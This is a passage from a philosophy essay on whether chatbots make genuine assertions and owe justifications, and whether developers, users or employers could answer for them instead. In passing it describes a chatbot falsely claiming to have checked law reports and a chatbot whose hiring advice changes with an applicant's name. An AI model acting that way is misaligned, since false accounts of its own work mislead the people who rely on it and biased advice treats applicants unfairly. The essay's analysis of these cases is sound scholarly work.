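Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that something can be partly a speech act. They call asserting and promising "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". This doubt is more troubling for the burden of justification than for assertion in general, because we can understand how a creature could have only some of the abilities that asserting requires, but it is less clear what owing half a justification would mean.

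Williams and Bayne don't spell this out, but a partial burden might include fewer duties rather than weaker ones. A parent may ask the toddler "Did you really?" and expect a yes or no, but wouldn't ask her for evidence. Chatbots can give arguments, cite pages and take claims back, so we could expect these things of them, while not yet expecting reliable accounts of why they said something. On this proposal, a sound argument about the carpet could meet the chatbot's whole burden. Saying "I checked the law reports" when it hadn't would still breach its duty, because it can avoid reporting a search it didn't do.

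Cappelen and Dever go further in the chatbots' favour. They think that theories of assertion, including those that define it by commitment, rely too much on features specific to humans. They propose that philosophers work out which of the norms an AI system could follow and then revise their notion of assertion to fit. Williams and Bayne object that this only promises a theory, since nobody has shown that the revised notion would be better than the existing ones. It also isn't obvious that the revised notion would include a duty to justify. If philosophers arrived at it by dropping whatever AI systems can't do, the entitlement argument might fail only because assertion had been redefined.

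Almotahari considers the proposal that chatbots make *quasi-assertions* rather than assertions, but transmit information in the same way. He replies that without the respect on which human assertion depends, models would be passing on knowledge in a fundamentally different way. In a footnote, he suggests that models may instead be more like reliable clocks. He draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells us something, and an indicator, from which we can tell something by observing it. If a chatbot is an indicator, we should ask how often it is right about such things, rather than "How do you know?", and treat its reasons as further readings from the same instrument. This fits the evidential objection well, but it gives up the idea that the chatbot owes anyone a justification.

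### Whether a developer or a user could answer instead

If the chatbot can't answer for its claims, perhaps someone else can. According to Williams and Bayne, the philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to the speech of a child whose father sends her to a shop to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, and Nickel thinks that people or companies, if anyone, are likewise ultimately responsible for what a machine says. This kind of view treats a machine's output as a *proxy assertion*, which one party makes through another.

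Williams and Bayne doubt that this applies to most conversations with chatbots, because nobody in particular is speaking through them. The father knows what his daughter will ask for, but the company that trained a model had no view about whether 3,599 is prime when the model answered, and no employee saw the question. The idea works better when an organisation adopts the output as its own. Green and Michel's example is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. A driver who contests a fine can expect the department to justify it.

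Williams and Bayne describe another difficulty, raised by Butlin and Viebahn, with treating a chatbot as a proxy. A proxy who reads out someone else's script only passes it on, but one who is free to choose her words, like a spokesperson, makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks and can be blamed if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that composes its own answers seems more like the spokesperson, so calling it a proxy brings back the question of whether it can assert.

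Even a developer that accepted responsibility would find it hard to give the missing reasons. It might say that its model answers 99% of questions about primes correctly, which would be a good reason to trust the answer about 3,599, perhaps better than anything the model could say about itself. But high average accuracy wouldn't help Maria, because a model can be accurate on average and still treat women unfairly. In the carpet case, the developer could find from its logs that no search took place. It could then withdraw the statement and apologise, but it couldn't make the statement true.

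Users are in a better position to take on the burden, and often do so without noticing. Someone who repeats a chatbot's claim in her own name makes an assertion, and she must answer for it whether or not the chatbot could. This is easy if she has multiplied 59 by 61 herself, but the tenant who tells her landlord that the courts are on her side will have to find the decisions. A lawyer who signs a filing likewise becomes responsible for its claims, as Schwartz and LoDuca learned.

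An employer that rejects Maria on the chatbot's advice has made its own decision, so it owes her any explanation that is due. Forwarding the chatbot's remark about experience isn't enough, because the employer followed a recommendation and didn't decide on the basis of experience either. It can instead read her application, decide how much experience the job needs and apply the same standard to Martin. If it then rejects both of them for lack of experience, that is its reason, just as the SEC could rely on its new reasons once it had decided again.

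The employer might say that it relied on the chatbot, but deferring works only if someone else can answer the challenge. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots can't assert, the employer has no speaker to defer to. It must defend the chatbot's advice as it would any other instrument's reading, with evidence that the chatbot is reliable for this purpose. If the employer has seen the advice change with the applicant's name, it has evidence that the chatbot is unreliable for this purpose.
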